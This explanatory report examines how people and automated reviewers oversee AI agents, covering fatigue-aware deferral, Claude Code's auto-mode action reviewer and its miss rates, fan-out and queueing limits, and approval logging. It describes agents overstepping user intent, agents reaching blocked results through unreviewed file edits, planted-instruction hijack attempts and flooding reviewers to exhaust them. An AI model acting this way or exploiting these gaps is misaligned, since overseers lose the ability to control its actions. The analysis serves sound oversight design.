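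### Learning when to defer

In the example, the filter judges only the action. A better filter would also consider who is going to review it. In machine learning, "learning to defer" means training a system to choose, case by case, between deciding by itself and passing the case to a human expert. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the standard formulation. A gate leaves a case to the AI with probability g and gives it to the human with probability 1 − g. Training looks for the gate that makes the following quantity as small as possible on average:

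g × [AI is wrong] + (1 − g) × [human is wrong],

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

The gate learns to send a case to the person when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. These cases can be quite different from the riskiest ones. A duplicate refund may be hard for a model to detect, but it is no easier for a reviewer who sees only one of the two payments, so escalating it does not help until the reviewer can see both.

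The basic method ignores the reviewer's time. If the person were slightly better at every kind of case, the gate would send them every case. Later versions add limits. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* describes one that gives each of several experts a workload limit and uses estimates of their errors to divide the cases among them. Another controls which cases may enter the review queue and the order in which people review them. The paper's own system has to learn while it runs, when the experts have backlogs and their answers arrive late.

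The standard formulation also assumes that the human is as accurate on the last case as on the first. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. Their gate tracks how many cases the person has already handled, and the number it may send has a lower and an upper limit. In one of their settings, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, and then declines towards 70%. The gate may therefore send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the AI later in the session.

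On four sets of images, this method was more accurate than earlier ones that sent people the same share of cases. But the people were simulated. Their errors came from the same family of curves that the method was built to handle, and they recovered only between sessions. The result shows that a gate can improve accuracy by accounting for fatigue if fatigue follows such a curve, but the experiment did not test whether it does in people who review agents' actions.

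### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Turan applies these ideas to agents that run commands. The test set contains 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying software to a staging server, and Turan deliberately included many hard ones. The risk is ambiguous for 54 actions, 23 are disguised or adversarial, and 16 look alarming, although most of these are harmless. By Turan's own labels, 42 actions are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and a language model gave the others a risk score from 0 to 100.

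With a reviewer who never errs, the best policy was to escalate almost everything. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant escalating nearly all the safe ones too. A stronger model did only modestly better.

It is also uncertain which labels are right. Turan had a language model label the set in the roles of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Agreement between the roles was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The model labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and only 45 as the cautious one. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones, but a company whose staff were this divided would have to decide whose tolerance for risk should apply before it could use labels to set its threshold.

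Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. After n reviews, the chance that this reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, 80% at the 35th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan ran the 125 actions through this model at every threshold and for three capacities.

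| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass at the optimum | Dangerous actions that pass if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions run without review if the system escalates too few actions, and the reviewer stops catching them if it escalates too many. At a capacity of 25, the best policy leaves more than a third of actions unreviewed and lets 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% under full escalation.

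Turan assumed the fatigue in this model, choosing the slope of 0.02 and the floor of 0.2 without testing any human reviewers, and says that the optimum follows from these assumptions. The percentages also don't indicate what would happen in an ordinary workplace, because two thirds of the test actions are dangerous and the model's reviewer, unlike a real one, makes no mistakes when fresh. In the model, if a reviewer's reliability falls steeply enough with each extra request, escalating every action can be less safe than escalating only some, even when the system choosing which ones to escalate is mediocre.

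For the invented company, the same formula with a capacity of 25 gives an average catch rate of about 29% over 400 reviews and about 80% over 60 reviews, if the bad actions arrive evenly. These rates are not far from the 20% and 75% assumed earlier, but both sets of figures rest on assumptions, so their similarity is not evidence of how people actually perform.

### Claude Code's automated reviewer

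Another response to reviewer fatigue is to take most decisions away from people. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced one such system as a research preview in March 2026. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default.

The system, as Anthropic described it in March, sorts actions into three tiers. In the first, tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions that the user's own rules allow. Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. In the second, edits to files inside the project also run without review. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and handoffs to subagents.

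The model first makes a fast check of each action, answering only yes or no, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding. Most actions pass the fast check, so the system uses the slower reasoning only where there is some doubt.

Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast check alone would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless calls, while the two together stopped 0.4%. However, the full system also missed more of the actions it should have stopped. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the fast check missed 6.6% and the full system 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The slower check can add misses but not remove them, because it reviews only the actions that the fast check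 flagged and can release them.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which about nine were missed, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The test also included only oversteps that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards. It therefore excluded any that nobody noticed, and those may well be harder for a model to recognise too.

When the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent normally receives the refusal and tries a safer approach, so a mistaken block usually requires one more attempt but no human time. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the blocked action. Runs with no user available used to end after repeated blocks, but now the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

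Claude Code's auto mode seldom refers actions to a person by default, so a company that wants people to decide certain actions has to specify them in advance. An explicit "ask" rule, for example for every push of code to a shared server, prompts the user even in auto mode. Telling the agent in conversation not to push also works, but less reliably, because the reviewing model reads the instruction from the conversation record and it can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long one. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule where the user needs a guarantee.

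If the March rates held for the invented company, the automated reviewer would stop 6.6 of the 8 bad actions and wrongly stop one or two good ones, which is better than either arrangement with a person. But those rates come from coding work at Anthropic, and miss rates depend heavily on the kind of task.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a model reviews an agent's actions and can stop them. They wrote 128 prompts for routine work on software infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target or the extent of the risk was not. Of the agent's actions that should have been stopped, 81% went through. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something were edits to project files, which skip the reviewing model by design. Agents often used such edits to reach the same result when the expected command was unavailable.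 Among the 160 actions that the model did review, it let through 70.3% of those that should have been stopped and stopped 31.9% of those that should have been allowed.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* describes its result as a test of a different workload, not a contradiction of Anthropic's figures, which seems right because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. The difference still matters to someone designing a filter. A filter that recognised only 19% of the company's bad actions would send about 1.5 of the 8 to a person, fewer than the inattentive reviewer stopped by looking at everything. Instructions as vague as "clean up the old accounts" are common in offices, and the automated reviewer did worst on them.

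Since these tests, the system has changed to normally use a newer model, and Anthropic reported better figures in August 2026. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in the experiment with paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research also inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, mainly by giving it more information about the repository. Misses fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

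In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Even without the reviewer, however, only 0.09% of such attempts on average succeeded against the latest models, so the result is weaker evidence for the reviewer than it appears. None of the August tests repeated the March test on real oversteps, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use. The 17% from March therefore remains Anthropic's most relevant figure for an agent that goes too far while trying to help, though the sample is small.

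### Equal accuracy, unequal amounts of review

A company that reserves human review for doubtful cases will want to know how many to expect. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *READY or Not* that an agent's accuracy is not enough to predict this number. They compared 16 AI systems on audits of patient records. Each system answered 750 questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence in each answer. Answers at or above a confidence threshold would stand, and a clinician would review the others.

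The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of answers that stand without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end correctly. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h was 90%. They used half of the cases to find the threshold that needed the least review, with some margin for error, and the other half to test it. A system passed only if the statistical lower bound on its reliability reached the target of 76%.

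GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. In a batch of 400 audits, that would be about 157 reviews for GPT-5.4 and 118 for Sonnet 5.

The difference lies in how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, Sonnet 5 gives the correct one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The stated figures need not be true probabilities for this purpose, so a system that is overconfident throughout can still be useful if it gives lower confidence when it is wrong.

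Such sorting was impossible for some systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent every case to a clinician. Coarse values can also distort comparisons between systems. Qwen 3.7 Plus sorted its answers better than MiniMax M3 and was equally accurate on the first half of the cases, yet needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold far overshot the target. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is therefore a good illustration but not a precise measure of either system.

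No clinician reviewed anything in this study, so the results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues calculated how far that rate could fall before each arrangement failed the test. With Sonnet 5, reviewers could be right in as few as 68% of the cases sent to them, but with GPT-5.4 they had to be right in at least 80.5%. GPT-5.4, which was worse at identifying its own errors, therefore needed both more reviews and more accurate ones. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate however many cases they receive, but the escalated cases may be the harder ones, and a clinician judging 157 cases may do worse than one judging 118.

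## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of requests also grows with the number of agents, because each one sends its own questions and approval requests to the same person. With enough agents, they spend more time waiting than working, or the person starts answering requests without reading them. Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can control effectively. Olsen and Goodrich (2003) proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as one way to measure how much of a person's attention a robot requires. Fan-out can be calculated the same way for software agents, though the values from robot experiments may not apply to them.

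### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave an agent alone before its work drops below an acceptable standard. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back up. Suppose an agent can run for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of someone's attention. Its cycle lasts 15 minutes and occupies the person for 3 of them, so the person can fit five such agents into the cycle:

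FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 12 / 3 + 1 = 5.

At any moment, four agents are working and the person is helping the fifth. This schedule works only if the agents need help one at a time, and it leaves the person no free time, so five is a maximum that a supervisor is unlikely to reach in practice.

Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is spent thinking. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: looking over all the robots to choose the one that needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering a command. Someone using a single ordinary program mostly does only the last two. Choosing and recalling take longer as the team grows, so a fan-out calculated from a trial with two agents will probably be too high for eight.

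Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for prize money by steering simulated robots through mazes to find hidden targets. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and fan-out was measured as the average number of robots in motion. It was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around them. Fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles, and fell to 4.0 in the original mazes when players had a smaller screen and had to scroll. Fan-out therefore depends on the agent, the task and the screen, so a figure quoted for an agent alone means little.

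The researchers' first attempt to measure neglect time failed. They put a robot at a random place in a maze and timed how long it ran before getting stuck, but players in the races left robots alone for much less time. The players redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, set shorter goals than the robots could manage, and watched robots that did not need watching.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a new model that separates the time a robot can operate by itself from the time a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out that people actually achieve falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both predicted too high a fan-out. A follow-up in a different setting, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human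 Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), also found the new model more accurate.

The simple formula shows that too much trust and too little both reduce the amount of work done. If the person leaves each 12-minute agent alone for only 6 minutes between 3-minute checks, there is time for only three agents. If the person leaves each agent alone for 20 minutes, there seems to be room for seven, but each agent stops after 12 minutes and stands idle for 8. In a strict 23-minute rotation, an average of 7 × 12/23 = 3.7 agents are working. With five agents and a person who returned on time, an average of four would be working.

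### Waiting time and the drone simulation

Agents do not need help strictly in turn, so some of them wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes before the person turns to it, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12/6 + 1 = 3. This estimate is cautious because it counts the wait as using up the person's time, although the person may be helping another agent meanwhile. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a forecast of how many vehicles someone could control.

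An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed it needs help. To find out how much each cause adds to the wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones on missions against air-defence targets. Nine were serving officers or in officer training, and none had flown drones operationally. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13.

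Three participants used each of four versions of the software. The plainest showed the schedule as a text table, another showed it as a timeline, and a third also predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which left the operator to handle exceptions and changes of plan.

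In the busier sessions, counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others. Operators' failure to notice that a drone needed attention, rather than queues, accounted for most of the waiting time: 63% in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. These shares are of Cummings and Mitchell's total for waiting, which also includes the time operators spent solving each problem.

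The version that predicted busy periods did badly. Its users became absorbed in rearranging the future schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate attention. In the busy sessions, they could not effectively control even their four drones.

The exact percentages are uncertain because only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Their measure of not noticing is also rough, because they counted any time when a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who paused to think before clicking on the drone would have been counted as unaware of the problem. Still, not noticing accounts for such a large share that some misclassification would hardly change the order of the causes. A company in the same position would gain more from a clear signal that an agent is stuck than from a quicker approval button.

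### Busy time and the queue

Busy time is the share of working time a person spends on the task, including perceiving and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example with 12 and 3 minutes, each agent takes up 20% of the person's time, so the person can supervise three agents without exceeding 70%, but not four. The studies concerned people supervising vehicles and similar systems, so for office work 70% is a starting point that a company should check against its own results.

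Both versions of the invented company's schedule exceed the 70% limit on busy time. Reviewing 400 actions at 72 seconds each fills all eight hours, and so does reviewing 60 actions at eight minutes each. At 70% busy time, a reviewer with 60 actions would have 5.6 minutes for each, still far more than 72 seconds.

Queueing theory helps to explain why people need slack. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people who check AI output. If requests arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

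wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m,

where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The first factor is 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

Suppose 50 requests arrive per hour and each takes one minute on average to review. The reviewer is busy 50/60 or 83% of the time, so the first factor is 5. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with most short and a few long, c² is 1 and the average wait is 5 minutes. Adding the one-minute review brings the decision latency to 6 minutes. At 25 requests per hour, the reviewer is busy 42% of the time and the latency is 1.7 minutes, so halving the requests removes more than two thirds of the delay. If each review took 72 seconds, 50 requests per hour would keep the reviewer busy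 100% of the time, and the queue would tend to grow all day.

These figures assume that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one reviewer handles them one at a time without tiring, and that each decision is final. Agents working on the same job violate most of these assumptions. If the same 50 requests arrive in groups of five, because five subagents finish together, the average latency rises from 6 minutes to 18. If the reviewer sends back one request in ten and the agent resubmits it, the reviewer handles about 56 an hour and each pass takes 13.5 minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that errors the reviewer misses also add work, because they return later as repairs.

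When four subagents need a result that a fifth has submitted for approval, a 6-minute wait leaves all five idle, for a total of 30 minutes of agent time. The reviewer's queue shows only one request and does not distinguish it from a request that delays no agents.

The formula also treats review time as fixed, but a reviewer under pressure can shorten it. Cutting the average review from 60 seconds to 45 reduces the latency at 50 requests an hour from 6 minutes to 2, which would look like a great improvement to anyone who saw only the log of decision times. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checking less is the rational response to a long queue, because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer lets more low-risk and medium-risk drafts through unread and spends less time on the rest. The model assumes an ideal reviewer who weighs the tradeoffs correctly, so the result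 doesn't depend on fatigue.

### From requests back to agents

An agent usually stops sending requests while it waits for an answer, so the queue from a fixed number of agents cannot grow without limit, but the waiting agents sit idle. The table again uses agents that run for 12 minutes and then need 3 minutes of attention, but these times are now averages, and the actual times vary randomly, again following an exponential distribution.

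| Agents | Person's busy time | Average wait for attention | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 minutes | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.4 minutes | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 9.8 minutes | 3.9 |

Four agents now keep the person just under 70% busy, because the agents spend some time waiting and so need attention less often. Going from five agents to eight adds only 0.7 of a working agent. Olsen and Wood expected this plateau once a person has no attention to spare, and warned that extra robots might even reduce the work done if they still need attention.

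Waiting time depends on the number of agents, so a figure measured with one team can't simply be used for a team of a different size. With four agents, the wait of 2.4 minutes gives a fan-out of 3.2 in Cummings and Mitchell's formula, which is less than four. With three agents, the wait of 1.4 minutes gives 3.7, so by this formula one person can supervise three agents but not four.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that the largest manageable team is always at least as large as the fan-out. The two conclusions are compatible because a sixth agent does get a little more work done, since the person can attend to it when the other five need nothing. If idle agents cost nothing and delay is harmless, a company can reasonably run more than five. If the person needs time to think about each decision, the company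 should run well under five.

### Several reviewers and one queue

With two reviewers and 100 one-minute requests an hour, the company could give each reviewer a separate queue or let both draw on a shared one. With separate queues, the average latency is 6 minutes, as before. A shared queue cuts it to 3.3 minutes because no request waits for one reviewer while the other is free.

The saving depends on both reviewers being able to judge any request equally fast. If unfamiliar jobs add 15 seconds to each review, 100 requests take 125 minutes of work, but two reviewers have only 120 minutes in an hour, so the shared queue never clears. A workable compromise is to send all requests from one job to the same reviewer and let the other step in when a request has waited too long.

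Robot research gives some support for such specialisation. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) studied several operators supervising independent robots together and found that specialisation correlated with performance. Their simulations also suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity, which agrees with the queueing argument. Neither result involved software agents.

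The order of answers also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager would accept. An agent can search old records, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Searching spares the manager a question, but each failure makes the next search less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success and the third, after two failures, has only a 14% chance.

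Wang, Liu and Wang proved that no rule which ranks each agent's question separately is optimal, because the cost of answering one question depends on which others are waiting. They also found that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since the answer can arrive while it works. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Over 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the manager always answers correctly and that each search's chance of success is known, so the savings in an office could be smaller.

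No ordering helps when there are too many requests. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes an explicit cap on total review time, for example 100 hours a week for all of an institution's examiners combined. Submissions above the cap wait. For the invented company's single reviewer, a cap of 70% of an eight-hour day would be 336 minutes. The company has to decide beforehand which agents to pause at the cap and whom to call in. Otherwise, the reviewer will read faster to keep up. A cap also limits the damage if someone deliberately floods the reviewer with requests to exhaust them, an attack that Turan includes in the model of a tiring reviewer.

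### Developers who run several coding agents

Programmers were among the first to run several agents at once in ordinary work, so there is some evidence of how many they choose to run. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises OpenAI's data on Codex, its coding agent, for the week ending 11 June 2026. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never ran two agents at the same time. Among OpenAI's staff, only 10.7% kept to one, and 28.6% ran five or more. These figures count running agents and don't measure how effectively people supervised them.

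In June 2026, Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers from their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding sessions in parallel (*ParallelPilot*, 2026). Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. They typically opened another session to fill the time while the first was busy.

All 14 developers described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a burden. One would return to a window and no longer remember what the agent in it was supposed to do. Others discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer without anyone noticing, which was also the main failure in the drone simulation. The developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification. Overlapping tasks also caused trouble, and one developer found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

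Long and colleagues drew five practices from the interviews: planning which tasks can run together, isolating them from one another, logging what each agent has done, observing all the agents in one place, and deciding which agent needs attention first. They built a tool to support these practices. It checks which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, keeps summaries of every session, and shows a dashboard where an agent blinks yellow when it has a question.

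Sixteen developers, most of them fairly new to parallel work, tried the tool in August. Each spent 20 minutes on one small software project with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it, in varying order. Each project had six tasks, including two that changed the same file and two that had to be done in order.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
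| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63%, and 14 of the 16 participants preferred the tool to their usual set-up. But the differences in perceived control and in redirecting agents were not statistically significant, though an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement in either. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose the tool and three chose working without it.

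Olsen and Wood's division of interaction time helps explain this pattern. The tool reduced the time participants spent finding the agent that needed help, and its summaries reduced the time they spent recalling what that agent was doing. It was much less useful for judging whether the agent's approach was right and deciding what to tell it, and may have made this harder for some participants. Participants said that piecing together each session's progress by hand had kept them familiar with the work, and one felt more inclined to keep moving forward than to inspect anything deeply.

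The 63% also doesn't account for required code review, because participants did not have to review or merge the agents' code. Long and colleagues only lightly checked that completed tickets matched real changes, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether anyone verified the code correctly. Reading all the code before accepting it would have added time to each ticket in both conditions and probably made the relative gain smaller. However, several people who used the tool first carried its planning habits into the session without it, which would have made the tool's advantage look smaller than it was.

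### How far the robot results carry over

Fan-out assumes that the agents are alike and independent, but an orchestrator's subagents are often neither. Unlike a set of independent robots, they can be commanded as a group. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* describes systems in which control takes the same effort however many robots follow, as when a person steers one robot and the rest keep formation. A user who gives one instruction to an orchestrator with 20 subagents is in a similar position. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that commanding robots in groups allowed larger teams but left operators less able to see and direct each robot. For a reviewer who has to approve individual refunds, that loss may outweigh the benefit of supervising more agents.

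Waiting usually does less harm with software agents than with drones, which may fly into danger, because a paused agent can often hold its state for hours. This is a reason to tolerate longer queues than Cummings and Mitchell would, except where a customer or another agent is also waiting.

Neglect time is harder to determine for software agents than for drones. An operator can see on a map that a drone has strayed off course, but a software agent that has misread its task can work for an hour and then report success. Its neglect time ended when it went wrong, even though it didn't ask for help. The time between an agent's requests can therefore be much longer than the time a supervisor can safely leave it alone.

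The largest difference between robots and software agents is in interaction time. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, a robot that could travel further alone took about as much effort per interaction as a simpler one, so fan-out rose almost directly with autonomy. A software agent that works longer, however, leaves more output to check. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced at least 33.9 tokens (word fragments) a second, while an adult reads about 5.3. At those rates, the output of a 12-minute run would take about 77 minutes to read. Supervisors don't read all of it, but even a selective review takes longer when there is more output.

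Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to recall what an agent was doing, plus 10 seconds to review each minute of its work. A 12-minute run then takes 3 minutes to review, and the fan-out is 5, as in the first example. If a better agent can run for an hour, the review takes 11 minutes and the fan-out is 60/11 + 1, or about 6.5. The old formula, with review time fixed at 3 minutes, would give 21. When review time grows with run length in this way, the fan-out never exceeds 7, however long the agents run.

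Long runs are becoming common. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than eight hours. For such work, halving the checking time from 10 seconds to 5 per minute of agent run time would raise the maximum number of agents one person can supervise from 7 to 13, while doubling the length of the run would barely change it.

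## Recording approvals, overrides and decision times

A company has to record every approval request to learn how long people take to check an agent's work and what they decide. Managers tend to judge reviewers by rates calculated from these records, such as the share of requests a reviewer refuses. Two companies can define the same rate quite differently, and none of these rates alone shows whether the decisions were right.

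### What to log for each request

Suppose a subagent asks at 11:05 to refund 900 euros for a faulty machine. A useful record of the request would contain the following:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and parent | Refund subagent, started by the orchestrator for job 118 |
| Exact action | Pay 900 euros to the customer's account ending in 20 |
| Risk class | Refund above 100 euros |
| Evidence shown | Customer's email, photograph of the machine, order record |
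| Request sent | 11:05:00 |
| Request opened | 11:38:20 |
| Decision made | 11:40:00 |
| Decision and reason | Changed to 450 euros, because the customer is keeping the machine |
| Outcome | Bank paid 450 euros at 11:41; no complaint within 30 days |

Recording the parent lets someone trace the request back to what the manager originally asked for. People who work with several agents often cannot do this from the screen. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests. One said it was impossible to see what the subagents were doing or what instructions they were following.

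Companies are most likely to leave out the list of evidence shown to the reviewer. If a reviewer approves a duplicate refund, the company needs that list to tell whether the reviewer overlooked the other payment or was never shown it. A more careful reviewer would have made the same mistake if the payment wasn't on the screen.

Companies learn about outcomes late, and mostly for actions that went ahead. A customer who receives the wrong amount may complain three weeks later, but when a reviewer refuses a refund, the company seldom learns whether paying it would have been right. The company can therefore use the log to identify some of the bad actions reviewers approved, but very few of the good ones they rejected.

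Claude Code can export a log that covers much of this list. According to Anthropic, each permission decision produces an entry that records whether the user approved, approved and asked not to be prompted again, refused, or closed the prompt without answering, or whether a rule or setting decided automatically. When tracing is on, a subagent's actions appear beneath the action that started it. The log omits the text of the command unless an administrator turns on a separate setting. This default protects confidential material, but it means the log shows that a user refused a command without showing which one.

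Some of the categories are easy to misread. A closed prompt counts as a rejection, although the user may only have wanted to type something else. In the interactive command-line version, "don't ask again" counts as the user's decision only once. Later actions under that permission are labelled as automatic decisions, as are harmless tools that never needed approval, so it's impossible to tell from the log how much work a single click has authorised. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code also recorded a technical failure of the prompt as a rejection by the user, which could have raised a company's override rate. Cowork, another Anthropic product, now has a separate label for when its automated check can't run, in which case, Anthropic notes, it denies the action.

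The timing data is also incomplete. Claude Code measures the wait for permission as one interval, separate from the action's run time. This gives the decision latency but not when the user began to look at the request.

### Rates and their denominators

On a hypothetical day, the company's agents carry out or propose 400 consequential actions. Standing permissions, which let a type of action run without a new decision, cover 250 of them. The other 150 go to a reviewer, who approves 132 unchanged, edits 4 and rejects 8. Six requests expire before the reviewer gets to them. The agents' work is divided into 50 runs, and staff interrupt 5 of these without being asked.

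| Rate | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | (rejections + edits) / decisions | 12/144 = 8.3% |
| Approval rate | unchanged approvals / decisions | 132/144 = 91.7% |
| Expiry rate | expired requests / requests | 6/150 = 4.0% |
| Standing-permission share | actions under standing permissions / all consequential actions | 250/400 = 62.5% |
| Interruption rate | interrupted runs / runs | 5/50 = 10.0% |

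For the same reviewer behaviour, a company that counted expired requests as rejections would report an override rate of 18/150, or 12%. One that counted every action under a standing permission as an approval would report 12/394, or 3%.

It helps to report rejections and edits separately as well as together, because an edit usually means the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong. Resubmissions can also distort the override rate. If a reviewer rejects a refund of 900 euros and then approves the agent's revised request for 450, the log contains one rejection and one approval, which gives an override rate of 50%. If the reviewer changes the amount to 450 directly, the log contains a single edit, and the rate is 100%. Linking the original and revised requests in the log prevents the same disagreement from producing different override rates in different systems.

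Standing permissions can make the approval rate at prompts differ from the share of actions that run. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. When the rules required asking about an excessive action, participants approved it 67% of the time (133 of 199). The "never" rules blocked another 31 excessive actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through, so 60% ran overall (148 of 245).

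### Two reviewers with the same override rate

On the original invented day, a person reviews all 400 actions, of which 8 are bad. Reviewer A stops 6 of the bad actions and 4 good ones. Reviewer B stops 10 actions at random.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions stopped, of 8 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Good actions stopped, of 392 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Override rate | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 2.5% |
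| False-stop rate | 1.0% | 2.5% |

B stops no bad actions on about four days in five, but a manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the two apart.

The reason is that three unknown quantities determine the override rate. If b is the share of proposals that are bad, c the catch rate and f the false-stop rate, then

override rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f.

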